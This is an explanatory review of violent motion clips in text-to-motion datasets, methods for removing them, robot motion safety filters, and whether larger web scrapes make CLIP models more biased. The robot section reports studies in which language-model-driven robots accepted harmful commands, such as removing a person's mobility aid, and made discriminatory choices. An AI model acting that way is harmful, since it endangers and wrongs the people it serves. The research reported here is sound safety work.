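Text-to-motion models train on the studio collection, HumanML3D, and the larger collection, Motion-X. They turn a sentence such as "a person does jumping jacks" into the movement of a 3D figure. Animators and game developers are the obvious users, but some humanoid robots can now also carry out the generated movements.

De Matteis and colleagues wrote a list of violent keywords by hand and flagged a clip if any of its text descriptions contained one.

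| | HumanML3D | Motion-X |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | 14,600 | 81,100 |
| Source | Studio motion capture | Video and motion capture |
| Descriptions per clip | About 3 | 1 |
| Flagged share | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| Implied number of flagged clips | 1,100 | 12,100 |
| Kicking | 3.4% | 4.9% |

Punching makes up another 1.7% of HumanML3D. In Motion-X, weapons such as guns and swords appear in up to 5.0% of clips, and the list also flags martial arts such as kung fu and taekwondo. The rarest flagged actions, beating in HumanML3D and stabbing in Motion-X, each make up less than 0.2% of its dataset.

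The keyword search is more likely to miss a violent clip in Motion-X than in HumanML3D, because a Motion-X clip has only one description that could contain a listed word, while a HumanML3D clip has about three. If 70% of the descriptions of violent clips used a listed word, one description would reveal 70% of violent clips and three independent ones would reveal 97%. The true shares would then be about 8% in HumanML3D and 21% in Motion-X, so the real gap could be wider than the published one.

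A keyword also doesn't indicate a movement's purpose. "Kick" can describe a football match as well as an assault. De Matteis and colleagues acknowledge that a movement can be appropriate in martial arts training and harmful elsewhere, and that animators have legitimate uses for violent motion. *SafeMo*, a later study of the same problem by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), shows how broad such a definition can be. Its examples of unsafe prompts include a person who "kicks something" and one who throws like a quarterback. The study also reports that its classifier, a language model, marked some golf and dance descriptions as partly harmful.

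A narrower definition would lower both shares and might close most of the gap between the datasets, much of which may come from weapons (swords and guns). If each clip falls under only one heading, leaving out kicks reduces the share to 4.3% in HumanML3D and 10.0% in Motion-X. Leaving out weapons as well reduces Motion-X to about 5.0% and HumanML3D to between 1.7% and 4.3%, depending on how many of HumanML3D's remaining flagged clips involve weapons.

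### Size or source?

De Matteis and colleagues present the higher share in Motion-X as a sign that risk grows as motion datasets scale, particularly with uncurated real-world material. But the source of the data would explain their figures at least as well as the size of the dataset. *The Quest for Generalizable Motion Generation*, a 2025 paper introducing another motion dataset, describes Motion-X as focusing mainly on sports and gaming. A small dataset with that focus would probably also have a high share of kicks and weapons.

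According to the dataset comparison in *RoMo* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), about 48,600 of Motion-X's clips were new and the rest came from earlier collections. If the older clips had the same violent share as HumanML3D, about 20% of the new ones would have to be violent to bring Motion-X's overall share to 14.9%.

Motion-X combines several datasets, so anyone with the data could separate the effect of source from the effect of size. Running the keyword list on each component dataset would show whether the violence is concentrated in a few of them. An expanded version, Motion-X++, adds 39,400 clips and would give a second size to compare.

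The dataset in *The Quest for Generalizable Motion Generation* combines 172,000 clips from 30 motion-capture collections with 56,000 from web and AI-generated video. If its builders' keyword counts were similar for studio and web clips, scraping would be a less likely cause of the high share in Motion-X. The studio portion is about twice the size of Motion-X, so a large motion dataset doesn't have to come mainly from the web.

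### Datasets with millions of clips

Motion datasets have since grown much larger than Motion-X. Sahili, Neji and Tabia (2025), in *Text-driven Motion Generation*, list a lack of diverse and natural data as a weakness of every main type of text-to-motion model. Web video is a cheap source of such data.

| Dataset | New clips | Total clips | Published violent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanML3D | None | 15,000 | 7.7% |
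| Motion-X | 48,600 | 81,100 | 14.9% |
| Motion-X++ | 39,400 | 120,500 | None found |
| MotionMillion | 560,000 | 2 million | None found |
| RoMo | 820,000 | 2.58 million | None found |

HumanML3D has no new clips in this count because its builders selected and described recordings from existing studio collections.

*Go to Zero* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents MotionMillion, a dataset built from web video, Motion-X and other existing datasets. The team's software cuts videos into single shots, tracks the people in them, estimates their joint positions and discards jerky or implausible results. None of these steps screens for violence, and the paper lists boxing and martial arts among the activities in the dataset. Even if only 1% of its clips were violent, MotionMillion would contain 20,000 violent clips, more than Motion-X does.

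*HumanDreamer* (2025) describes a similar approach for 1.2 million pairs of text and body poses collected from public datasets and the internet. Its filters check the quality of the video, the visible person and the caption.

RoMo's builders had more control over which activities entered their dataset, because they wrote a catalogue of 2,065 kinds of activity and had a language model compose search queries for each one. The violent share of the dataset therefore depends partly on the catalogue. If boxing and gardening get the same number of searches, boxing can take up far more of the dataset than it does of the web.

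The builders also filtered for movement, which could affect the violent share. They gave each clip a score for how much its joints moved:

dynamic score = 0.7 × average joint speed + 0.3 × average range of movement

Punches and kicks are fast, so requiring all clips to meet the same minimum score could increase their share of the dataset. Of MotionMillion's new clips, 31.55% score at least 0.5. If 60% of the violent clips did, keeping only clips that meet that threshold would nearly double the violent share. Zhang and colleagues avoided most of this effect by ranking clips within each category, so fishing clips are compared with other fishing clips rather than with acrobatics.

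RoMo would be easy to audit because each clip has five descriptions and a label for its specific action. An auditor could count punches by label and check a sample against the original video. The dataset should contain few real fights, because its builders kept only scenes with one visible person. Punches in RoMo are usually aimed at the air, a bag or someone outside the picture.

### Retraining without the flagged clips

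To find out what the violent clips contribute, De Matteis and colleagues trained two text-to-motion models, MoMask and BAMM, from scratch without them. Training MoMask on a cleaned dataset took about a day on one high-end processor, according to their preprint. Wang and colleagues, in *SafeMo*, also trained a third model, DiP, from scratch without violent clips.

Both teams used a retrieval test, in which software compares a generated movement with its own prompt and, in the standard version, 31 unrelated prompts. The score is how often the movement matches its own prompt best, so guessing would give about 3%. A lower score on violent prompts suggests that the model follows them less well.

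| Model and training dataset | Violent prompts, all clips | Violent prompts, retrained | Safe prompts, all clips | Safe prompts, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoMask, HumanML3D | 17.6% | 11.8% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| BAMM, HumanML3D | 18.0% | 11.2% | 51.9% | 45.0% |
| DiP, HumanML3D | 30.8% | 24.9% | 48.2% | 47.6% |
| MoMask, Motion-X | 32.2% | 17.2% | 38.4% | 32.1% |

Removing the flagged clips lowered the score on violent prompts by 19% to 47%, but every retrained model still did much better than guessing. Many violent prompts also contain harmless actions, such as a step forward, which a retrained model can still get right. A retrained model may also produce a kick by combining ordinary leg swings, or may have learned from violent clips that the keyword list missed. The retrieval score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

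De Matteis and colleagues also used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to measure how closely generated movements resembled real violent clips. FID compares the statistics of two sets and is zero when they match. For MoMask, retraining raised this distance from 1.2 to 16.4 on HumanML3D, but only from 6.9 to 9.9 on Motion-X. A larger distance means the movements look less like the violent clips, but a model that produced nonsense would also have a large distance.

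The team therefore added a test that hides the violent words in a prompt, so that "A person gives a kick" becomes "A person gives a ***", and measures how well the generated movement fits the rest. Lower scores are better. The retrained MoMask model, which the team treats as the ideal, scored better than the original on HumanML3D (4.5 versus 5.6) but worse on Motion-X (10.4 versus 9.3).

These experiments show that the flagged clips affect how models respond to violent prompts, but they do not measure what share of generated movements a viewer would call violent.

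The effect on safe movement is also uncertain. In the table, MoMask's score on safe Motion-X prompts falls by 6.3 percentage points after retraining. In the team's preprint, the fall is only 1.2 points for the same comparison. Neither team reports training a control model after removing an equal number of random clips, which would show how much of the loss comes from having less data.

### Replacing parts of a model's movement vocabulary

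De Matteis and colleagues also tried to remove violence from finished models. MoMask and BAMM work with a codebook, a learned table of short movement patterns. A prompt produces a sequence of entries from this table, and a decoder turns the sequence into continuous movement. For each entry, the team compared how many violent and safe clips use it:

violence score of an entry = violent clips that use it / safe clips that use it

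They then replaced the highest-scoring entries with a randomly chosen safe entry, plus a little noise. This takes about 15 seconds and needs no further training.

In the preprint's tests on HumanML3D, replacing four entries raised MoMask's distance from real violent clips to 3.6. Replacing 16 raised it to 12.9, close to the retrained model's 13.6, and replacing 32 raised it to 15.3. The team also did the reverse, inserting particular entries into the sequences for harmless prompts. One entry made the figure kick high with its left leg, and another made it kick lower with its right. This is good evidence that a few entries can encode a specific violent movement.

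The published results show that the method works much better on HumanML3D than on Motion-X:

| Model and training dataset | Distance from violent clips, original | After replacing entries | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoMask, HumanML3D | 1.2 | 15.7 | 16.4 |
| BAMM, HumanML3D | 1.0 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| MoMask, Motion-X | 6.9 | 7.1 | 9.9 |

On HumanML3D, replacing entries closed about 95% of the gap between the original MoMask model and the retrained one. On Motion-X, it closed only 6% of the gap, and the retrieval score on violent prompts fell only from 32.2% to 31.7%, possibly because Motion-X contains more kinds of violence, spread over entries also used for dance and sport.

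Wang and colleagues object that replacing shared entries damages everyday movement. The published scores give this objection little support, since MoMask's retrieval score on safe prompts fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. Their own method, SafeMo, has a larger cost. It first trains a small add-on that makes DiP worse at safe movement and better at unsafe movement, and then subtracts the change:

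new parameters = original parameters − α × change

A classifier sets α to 2 for unsafe prompts and 0.05 for safe ones. DiP's retrieval score on violent prompts fell from 30.8% to 8.6%, but its score on safe prompts also fell, from 48.2% to 38.6%. The animated figures sometimes stood still or slid their feet along the ground.

Researchers have begun similar work on video. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that text-to-video models readily depict kicking, stabbing and shooting. It describes experiments to locate the part of a model that encodes such actions, but doesn't relate the actions to the share of violent content in the training data.

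### A kick at a ball and a kick at a person

A model that has never learned to kick cannot animate a football match, and a robot may need the same movement to push a door open. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CSF*, leave the model's abilities intact and judge each movement by its target. Their filter starts from written rules, such as one against striking a person. For each rule, the motion generator produces an unsafe example and a safe alternative. The filter then measures how far the current movement, x, has gone from the safe example towards the unsafe one:

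margin = −(x − safe) · (unsafe − safe) / ‖unsafe − safe‖

A negative margin means the movement is closer to the unsafe example. The filter corrects such a movement if the command or scene involves someone a rule protects, but the same kick can go ahead if only a ball is present.

The team tested the filter on four motion generators with 28 pairs of unsafe and harmless commands, producing 2,688 clips. The filter cut dangerous movements to a tenth of their unfiltered rate on three generators and to a fifth on the fourth. It preserved 88–100% of harmless movements, a figure that includes clips it moved closer to a chosen safe alternative.

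The test counted a movement as dangerous when a limb moved unusually fast and far, which is only a rough proxy for hitting someone. It also gave the filter a list of what was in the scene, so the results do not include camera errors.

Yang and colleagues did use a camera when they ran the system on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. When the command named a pillar but a person was in view, the filter redirected the punch. With only the pillar present, the robot punched as instructed. In another trial, a person came into view after the robot had started to strike an object, and the robot did not complete the blow. These trials show that the system can work on a real robot, but not how often it fails.

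A motion clip usually records the body but not the target of the movement. When a dataset audit uses keywords to count violent motion clips, the resulting share is therefore closer to a measure of what a model could learn to do than of how much harm the dataset depicts.

### How robot data grows

The Open X-Embodiment collaboration (2023) pooled 60 datasets, mostly demonstrations in which people steered the robots, into more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. For *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), 50 people recorded 76,000 demonstrations, totalling 350 hours, in 564 scenes over a year. The AgiBot World project (2025) used about 100 robots to collect more than a million demonstrations. In November 2025, the company Generalist said it had 270,000 hours of data on handling objects and was adding 10,000 hours a week.

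Developers also use first-person video from cameras people wear while they work. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2022) contains about 3,670 hours of daily activity from nine countries. In November 2025, the company Build AI released Egocentric-10K, with 10,000 hours from more than 2,000 factory workers. Such video is curated rather than scraped, though it raises its own questions about consent and labour.

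Scraped web video is cheaper, but it shows human bodies, not robot commands. Software must first estimate a person's movements and then convert them to a robot's joints. The large motion datasets already contain the estimated movements, so a humanoid robot could learn violent movements from them even if nobody deliberately taught it to fight.

Vision-language-action models take in scraped material before they are trained on robot data. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) trained *OpenVLA* on 970,000 robot demonstrations, but they started from a language model and image encoders that other developers had already trained, largely on web data. Auditing only the demonstrations would miss everything those components had learned. Adding demonstrations would not change the web data, so the size of a robot dataset is a poor guide to how much scraped material influenced the robot.

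### What harm means in robot data

No published audit appears to measure the share of harmful or hazardous content in Open X-Embodiment, DROID, AgiBot World or the first-person collections. Recordings of robots doing tasks such as folding towels probably contain few slurs and little pornography. The more likely problems are collisions, unsafe use of tools and private details in the background.

Collisions might be the easiest kind of unsafe movement to count. Many robots record their joint positions and some record forces, so software could search for sudden stops or spikes in force, and people could check the results. If one demonstration in a thousand contained a collision, a dataset of a million would contain 1,000 such demonstrations. Those recordings need not make the robot less safe, and if labeled as failures, they could help a model learn what to avoid.

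Unsafe tool use is harder to judge because it depends on the surroundings. Carrying a knife to a chopping board is normal, but carrying it blade-first towards a child is dangerous. An auditor would need to see the video, the instruction and the robot's path together. A keyword search for "knife" would mostly return cooking tasks.

The share of harmful data could be much higher if privacy risks are counted. A large part of first-person video may show a face, a screen or the inside of a home, even when every action is safe. For example, 0.1% of a dataset could show collisions while more than 50% contains personal information, a difference that a single figure for "harmful robot data" would not show.

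### Robots that use web-trained models

Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, tested a simulated robot arm that used CLIP to connect words with objects, which were blocks bearing photographs of people's faces. They gave the robot 62 commands, such as putting "the criminal" or "the doctor" in a box. Nothing in a photograph shows that a person is a criminal, so a safe system should refuse or do nothing.

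The robot often acted anyway. It chose men 8% more often than women overall, and it chose Black women least. It picked Black men as "criminals" and Latino men as "janitors" about 10% more often than white men. When asked for a doctor, it was less likely to pick women of any ethnicity than men.

CLIP is a plausible source of these choices, because nobody had taught the arm to associate faces with crimes or jobs. But Hundt and colleagues did not vary CLIP's training data, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a larger scrape would make the robot worse. To test that, researchers would need to train the same arm on the same demonstrations with several versions of CLIP, each trained on a scrape of a different size.

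A later study, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024), tested several language models that make decisions for robots. The researchers asked how a robot should treat people with different identities, and some answers labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. Every model also failed a safety test on harmful tasks. Models accepted instructions such as taking away a person's mobility aid. These were written answers, so a robot with other safeguards might not have carried them out.

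*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents in simulated homes on 450 hazardous tasks and 300 safe ones. The most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks when the instructions were detailed. The models in these studies are now old, and current models may refuse at very different rates.

Refusing harmful commands is only part of physical safety, since a robot can also cause an accident while doing a harmless task. In *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built test questions from robot images and hospital injury reports, then gave models written rules of conduct, a "constitution", to apply. With the best set of rules, the models' judgements agreed with people's 84.3% of the time. The rules improved the answers without any change to the training data, so a robot's behaviour in such tests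 does not directly measure what its dataset contains.

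## How image models change when trained on a larger scrape

Training on a larger scrape has not made image models consistently more biased. In the best-known comparison, a large model became far more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals when its training data grew from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs, but smaller models became less likely to do so. Comparisons of many models suggest that a dataset's contents matter more than its size. Almost all of this research tests for stereotypes about gender, race and appearance, so it can't show whether a larger scrape makes models produce more pornography or abuse.

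### Comparing two versions of one model

Most of the evidence comes from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP models on public datasets and releases saved versions of them, called checkpoints. Researchers give the same test to checkpoints that have the same architecture but different training data, and attribute any difference in the results to the data.

Three architectures have checkpoints trained on both LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. All three are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them together. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have about 150 million parameters each and use patches 32 and 16 pixels wide, respectively. ViT-L/14 has 428 million parameters and uses patches 14 pixels wide.

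A difference in behaviour between LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en checkpoints could come from the size of the dataset, its contents or the length of training. LAION-2B-en has a looser match threshold than LAION-400M and a slightly higher rate of hateful captions. Most LAION-2B-en checkpoints also trained for longer, processing 32 or 34 billion examples, while a LAION-400M checkpoint typically processed 13 billion in 32 passes through its dataset.

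### The "criminal" label

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested 14 OpenCLIP checkpoints on 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Dataset. The people photographed had consented, been paid and described their own race and gender by choosing from a fixed list. They all wear the same grey T-shirt and have a neutral expression, against a white background.

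The team offered each model eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". OpenAI had used the last seven in its own test of CLIP, and the team added "human being". Each label went into a sentence such as "A photo of a criminal". The model gave every photograph a match score with each sentence, and a function called softmax turned the eight scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

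probability of label j = exp(100 × scoreⱼ) / sum of exp(100 × score) over all eight labels

The label with the highest probability counts as the model's prediction.

Birhane and colleagues had run the same test on ViT-L/14 alone in their 2023 preprint, which gives the clearest figures:

| Training data | All faces labelled "human being" | Black men labelled "criminal" | Black women labelled "criminal" | Accuracy on ImageNet |
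|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private dataset (400 million pairs) | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% | 75.3% |
| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% | 73.9% |
| LAION-2B-en | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% | 75.4% |

When trained on the larger dataset, the model recognised everyday objects slightly better, but it labelled 72 of the 93 Black men as criminals, up from 13 with the smaller dataset.

The 2024 study reports that the probability of "criminal" rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in ViT-L/14, but fell by 20% and 47% respectively in the smaller ViT-B models. These are probably percentage points, because the preprint's figures for Black men correspond to a rise of 63 points, whereas a relative rise of 65% from 14% would reach only 23%.

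The animal labels became rarer with the larger dataset, although their probabilities were already close to zero. "Human being" became more common in the small models. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the effect of a larger dataset depends on model size, and that large models become more likely to label Black and Latino people as criminals.

### How far to trust the result

The conclusion about large models depends on one architecture. Ten of the 14 checkpoints were trained on LAION-400M and four on LAION-2B-en, and ViT-L/14 is the only large architecture trained on both. The 597 photographs are enough to measure the difference between those two models, but they can't show whether another pair of large models would differ in the same way. Even retraining ViT-L/14 from a different random starting point might change the result.

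Models trained on the same data also differed widely. Among those trained on LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 labelled 14% of the Black men as criminals and ViT-B/32 labelled close to 100%. That gap is wider than the one between the two versions of ViT-L/14, and the highest rate came from the smaller dataset. The different starting points may also help explain why the smaller model, ViT-B/32, improved with more data while ViT-L/14 got worse, since ViT-B/32 had little room to get worse.

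The test exaggerates small differences in match scores. Suppose a photograph scores 0.22 with "criminal", 0.21 with "human being" and 0.18 with each of the other six labels. Softmax gives "criminal" a probability of 68%. If the score for "human being" rises by 0.02, the probability of "criminal" drops to 26% and the prediction changes to "human being".

The choice of labels also makes an offensive answer more likely. A model has to pick one of the eight labels, seven of which are offensive, even if none fits well. The only neutral label is a phrase that few people would use in a caption. Someone posting a portrait is more likely to write "man", "woman" or a name.

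The photographs may add to the problem, because a front-facing picture of an unsmiling person against a plain wall looks like a police photograph. A model that had learned to recognise that style might label people of any race "criminal", which would fit the high rates for other groups. With the larger dataset, ViT-L/14 gave the label to 77% of Black, 71% of Latino, 61% of White and 28% of Asian faces. (These figures seem to cover only men, since 77% matches the preprint's rate for Black men.) The differences between groups are still a serious bias, but much of the rise affected White men too.

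Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels, sentence templates or architectures could easily reverse their results, and that batch size and training length probably mattered. They argue that they made the most standard choice at every step and still found harm. Finding harm under standard choices is a good reason to distrust these models with pictures of people, but it is weaker evidence that dataset size caused the change.

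### The same architectures on other photographs

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, tested ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 on two other collections, FairFace and PATA. They used about 11,000 of FairFace's close-up Flickr portraits, balanced across seven racial categories and two genders. PATA contains 4,934 pictures of people in settings such as offices and laboratories.

The team counted how often a model's best-matching label was about crime. It did the same for negative traits of two kinds: "communion", which roughly means warmth, and "agency", which roughly means assertiveness and competence. It also measured how unevenly the labels fell on different groups:

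skew = (higher group's rate / lower group's rate) − 1

If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the skew is 0.5. For race, the team averaged the skew over all pairs of groups. The table shows how four of the measures changed between LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en:

| Model and photographs | Crime labels | Negative communion | Negative agency | Racial skew in crime labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
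| ViT-B/32, FairFace | 6% → 5% | 16% → 42% | 2% → 9% | 1.64 → 1.30 |
| ViT-L/14, FairFace | 3% → 3% | 20% → 17% | 35% → 36% | 2.76 → 4.02 |
| ViT-B/32, PATA | 8% → 7% | 10% → 15% | 7% → 9% | 0.69 → 1.34 |
| ViT-L/14, PATA | 8% → 7% | 18% → 13% | 28% → 12% | 2.18 → 4.64 |

Crime labels did not become more common in any of the four comparisons. The results differed most from those on the Chicago photographs for ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B-en, which gave crime labels to only 3% of the FairFace portraits. Even if all of those labels had gone to Black men, fewer than half of the Black men would have received one, compared with 77% in the Chicago test. The most likely reasons are that the FairFace test used different labels and more varied photographs.

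Racial skew in crime labels did rise for ViT-L/14 on both collections, which supports part of the 2024 finding. But the skew is unstable when a label is this rare. If a model labels 5% of one group and 1% of another as criminal, the skew is 4. If the lower rate falls to 0.5%, the skew rises to 9, even though the model labels fewer people as criminals.

Al Sahili and colleagues' results don't support their claim that every measure of bias got worse with the larger dataset. Skew rose in 14 of 24 comparisons and fell in 10, across two models, two collections, three kinds of label and two attributes (race and gender). A coin tossed 24 times would split at least that unevenly more than half the time.

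The results for negative traits reverse the pattern from the Chicago photographs. When trained on the larger dataset, the small model assigned negative traits more often on both collections, while the large model mostly assigned them less often or about as often. More data therefore does not consistently harm large models and help small ones.

Changing the source of the data had a more consistent effect than enlarging it. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, trained on a private dataset, gave a negative communion label to 62% of FairFace portraits, compared with 16% for the version trained on LAION-400M. For ViT-L/14, the figures were 55% and 20%. In all four combinations of model and photographs, switching between these two datasets changed the rate of negative communion labels by more than enlarging LAION did. The two datasets are about the same size, so size can't explain the gap, but OpenAI's training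 process may have differed in other ways.

### First impressions of faces

*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) makes a better-controlled comparison that separates the amount of data from the length of training. It uses 27 CLIP models, one for each combination of three architectures, three datasets (80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION image-text pairs) and three lengths of training (3, 13 and 34 billion examples).

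The team tested whether these models reproduce people's judgments of strangers' faces. It used 1,004 computer-generated faces, each rated on 34 attributes by at least 30 people. Some attributes, such as hair colour, are visible, while others, such as trustworthiness, can't be determined from a face. A model that reproduces people's ratings of the latter has learned a shared prejudice.

For each attribute, the researchers compared a face's match scores with two opposite descriptions, such as "someone who is outgoing" and "someone who is shy". They then ranked the faces by the difference and correlated this ranking with the human one. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives the average over the nine models trained on each dataset:

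| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Cute | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Electable | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Expanding the training data from 80 million to 400 million pairs brought large, statistically significant increases for half of the attributes. When the data grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, only nine of the 34 changes were significant, and seven of those were increases. About two significant changes would be expected by chance alone.

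The biggest of these late changes was for trustworthiness. The models already matched people's judgements of who looks smart, electable or gay fairly well at 400 million pairs, and the match for smart and electable did not improve after that. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that impressions of invisible traits such as trustworthiness and sexuality emerge only with the largest dataset, which is true of trustworthiness but not of sexuality.

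In a regression that also included model size and training length, dataset size had a clear but small effect. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B-en raised the predicted correlation by about 0.07. Agreement among human raters had a much larger effect. Training length had no detectable effect, so it is less likely to explain differences between OpenCLIP checkpoints in general, though it could still matter for a particular pair.

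This is the best evidence that size itself can strengthen a bias. The 80-million-pair dataset is a subset of LAION-2B-en. If the subset is random, the two datasets have the same mix of content, and the rise in the trustworthiness correlation from −0.06 to 0.36 must come from having more examples. A model may need billions of pairs to learn a weak association that appears in few captions. But the measure also rises when a model perceives images more accurately. For example, a model that gets better at recognising smiles will agree more with people about who looks happy, which is not a harm.

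### Wider comparisons

Studies that cover more datasets have found that bias falls or stays the same as datasets grow. In 2022, Berg and colleagues compared gender bias in nine CLIP models and found less in those trained on larger datasets. With so few models, a couple of unusual datasets could produce that trend.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, examined 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets of 12 million to 5 billion pairs. They used 26 association tests modelled on psychological tests of unconscious bias. Each measures whether a model places one group closer than another to pleasant words or images. The team then predicted the strength of the association from four properties of each model:

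bias = constant + effect of dataset family + effect of architecture + b₁ × log(parameters) + b₂ × log(dataset size)

It also allowed the effects of model size and dataset size to vary between kinds of test.

Dataset family significantly affected the score, but architecture, number of parameters and dataset size did not. Models trained on LAION scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those trained on the 12-million-pair Conceptual Captions dataset, and those trained on CommonPool scored 0.40 higher. Models trained on DFN, a family of datasets whose makers used a neural network to choose the image-text pairs that would most improve performance, scored highest, at 0.61 above the same baseline. The Conceptual Captions models may have scored low because the dataset's builders replaced people's names with a generic word for "person", but Ghate and colleagues did not test this.

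The regression can't rule out a modest effect of dataset size. Because it controls for dataset family, only families that come in several sizes, such as LAION, provide information about size. The bias tests also include harmless preferences for flowers over insects and for musical instruments over weapons, and these were strongest in the models that performed best. DFN's high bias score could partly reflect better recognition of flowers and weapons.

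Still, a quality filter can plausibly pass its own biases on to a dataset. When Schuhmann and colleagues released LAION-5B, they warned that choosing pairs with CLIP could worsen biases CLIP already has, and cited cases in which CLIP scored a malicious caption as a better match for a picture than a harmless one. A larger dataset built with the same filter would be selected with the same biases.

Only one study appears to have covered tens of billions of pairs. In it, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found no consistent change in gender bias between 1 billion and 100 billion pairs of the same composition. This is the strongest evidence that size alone does not increase gender bias, but the result may not hold for a scrape that nobody has screened for harmful images.

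### Predicting a model's bias from its training data

If a dataset's composition matters more than its size, researchers should be able to predict a model's stereotypes by counting who appears with which words in its training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) made these counts for almost the whole dataset. They recovered 376 million of its images, used software to detect people, and discarded figures too small to judge, which left 200 million figures in 108 million images.

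A classifier then labelled each person's apparent gender and race. It was trained on pictures on which three other AI models mostly agreed. The gender labels were reliable: they were 97% accurate on test images, and a human check found no confusion between men and women. The race labels were much less certain. The classifier agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (0.64 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that people judge race from pictures inconsistently.

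About 42% of the figures were men and 35% were women. Men appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than their share of the dataset would predict. Black people appeared with these words 51% more often than expected, Middle Eastern people 206% more often, and White people 22% less often. A picture of a crime victim or a police officer can also have a crime-related caption, so these figures do not mean the captions call people criminals.

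To link the data to models' behaviour, the team took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, it found the captions that contained it and kept those whose images showed only men or only women. It then calculated the female share:

x = images showing only women / (images showing only women + images showing only men)

The team measured how strongly a CLIP model associated the same word with women. It compared the word's average match score with pictures of women and with pictures of men, and divided the difference by the spread of the scores:

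y = (average score with women − average score with men) / standard deviation of the scores

For Stable Diffusion, y was the share of women among up to 100 single-person pictures generated from a prompt such as "A picture of a sailor".

Girrbach and colleagues plotted x against y, with one point per word, and fitted a straight line. R², the fraction of the variation in y that the line accounts for, was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71 for CLIP, depending on the set of test pictures, and 0.63 or 0.64 for two versions of Stable Diffusion. A dozen CLIP models followed the same pattern, though the fit was weaker for a second word list that included more general terms. The researchers summarise this as predicting 60–70% of gender bias.

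The line predicts which words a model associates with women or men, but a high R² doesn't mean the model is only as biased as its data. Suppose a generator doubled every imbalance between men and women in its training data, turning 60–40 splits into 70–30 and 70–30 splits into 90–10. The points would still lie exactly on a straight line, so R² would be 1.

The remaining 30–40% has several possible causes. A word can pick up a gender association indirectly. If "engineer" often appears in captions with "helmet", and "helmet" mostly appears with men, a model may link engineers with men more strongly than the direct count suggests. The training method could also strengthen or weaken associations, which the team could test only by training new models. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three percentage points. Some of the gap is probably measurement error, since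 changing the test pictures alone moved R² from 0.57 to 0.71.

The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White, so the method can't yet explain why one model labelled so many Black men as criminals. The makeup of the training data alone is also unlikely to explain it, since models trained on the same LAION-400M data had rates ranging from 14% to nearly 100%.

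### Why this points to composition

The fit suggests that bias depends on the mix of people in the dataset rather than its size, because x is a share. Adding data changes x, and therefore the predicted bias, only if the new data has a different mix. For example, if the new images show a higher share of male sailors than the existing ones, x falls and the model should associate "sailor" more strongly with men.

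Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a much larger dataset than LAION-400M, in which Girrbach and colleagues counted people. The shares of women and men in LAION-400M still predicted Stable Diffusion's gender bias about as well as CLIP's. This is only a partial check, but it is what one would expect if the mix of women and men for each word stayed roughly constant as LAION grew.

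The study did not test the effect of size directly, because the CLIP models it used were all trained on LAION-400M. With a larger dataset, the same imbalance in the data could produce a stronger bias in the model. A larger dataset could also help a model learn associations that are too rare to learn from a smaller one, as seems to have happened with trustworthiness. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train models on datasets of two sizes, each in two versions, one with the original mix of people and one with a rebalanced mix.

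One audit partly answers whether a dataset's composition changes as a scrape grows. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about half a million links each from the English and multilingual parts of the cleaned 2024 release of LAION-5B. Fewer than half of the links yielded a usable image. They found 79,902 faces large enough to analyze and estimated each person's age, gender and race with two separate tools.

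The two parts were almost identical. In both, most people were adults aged 20 to 39, men outnumbered women, and 50–60% of people were White. The multilingual part skewed slightly older, more male and more racially diverse. In the combined sample, angry faces were disproportionately male and happy ones disproportionately female.

One tool estimated the share of men at 57–61% and the other at above 70%, a wider gap than the one between the two parts of the dataset. The comparison between the parts is more reliable than the exact figures, because each tool's errors probably affect both parts similarly. They would not if a tool misclassified particular groups that were more common in one part.

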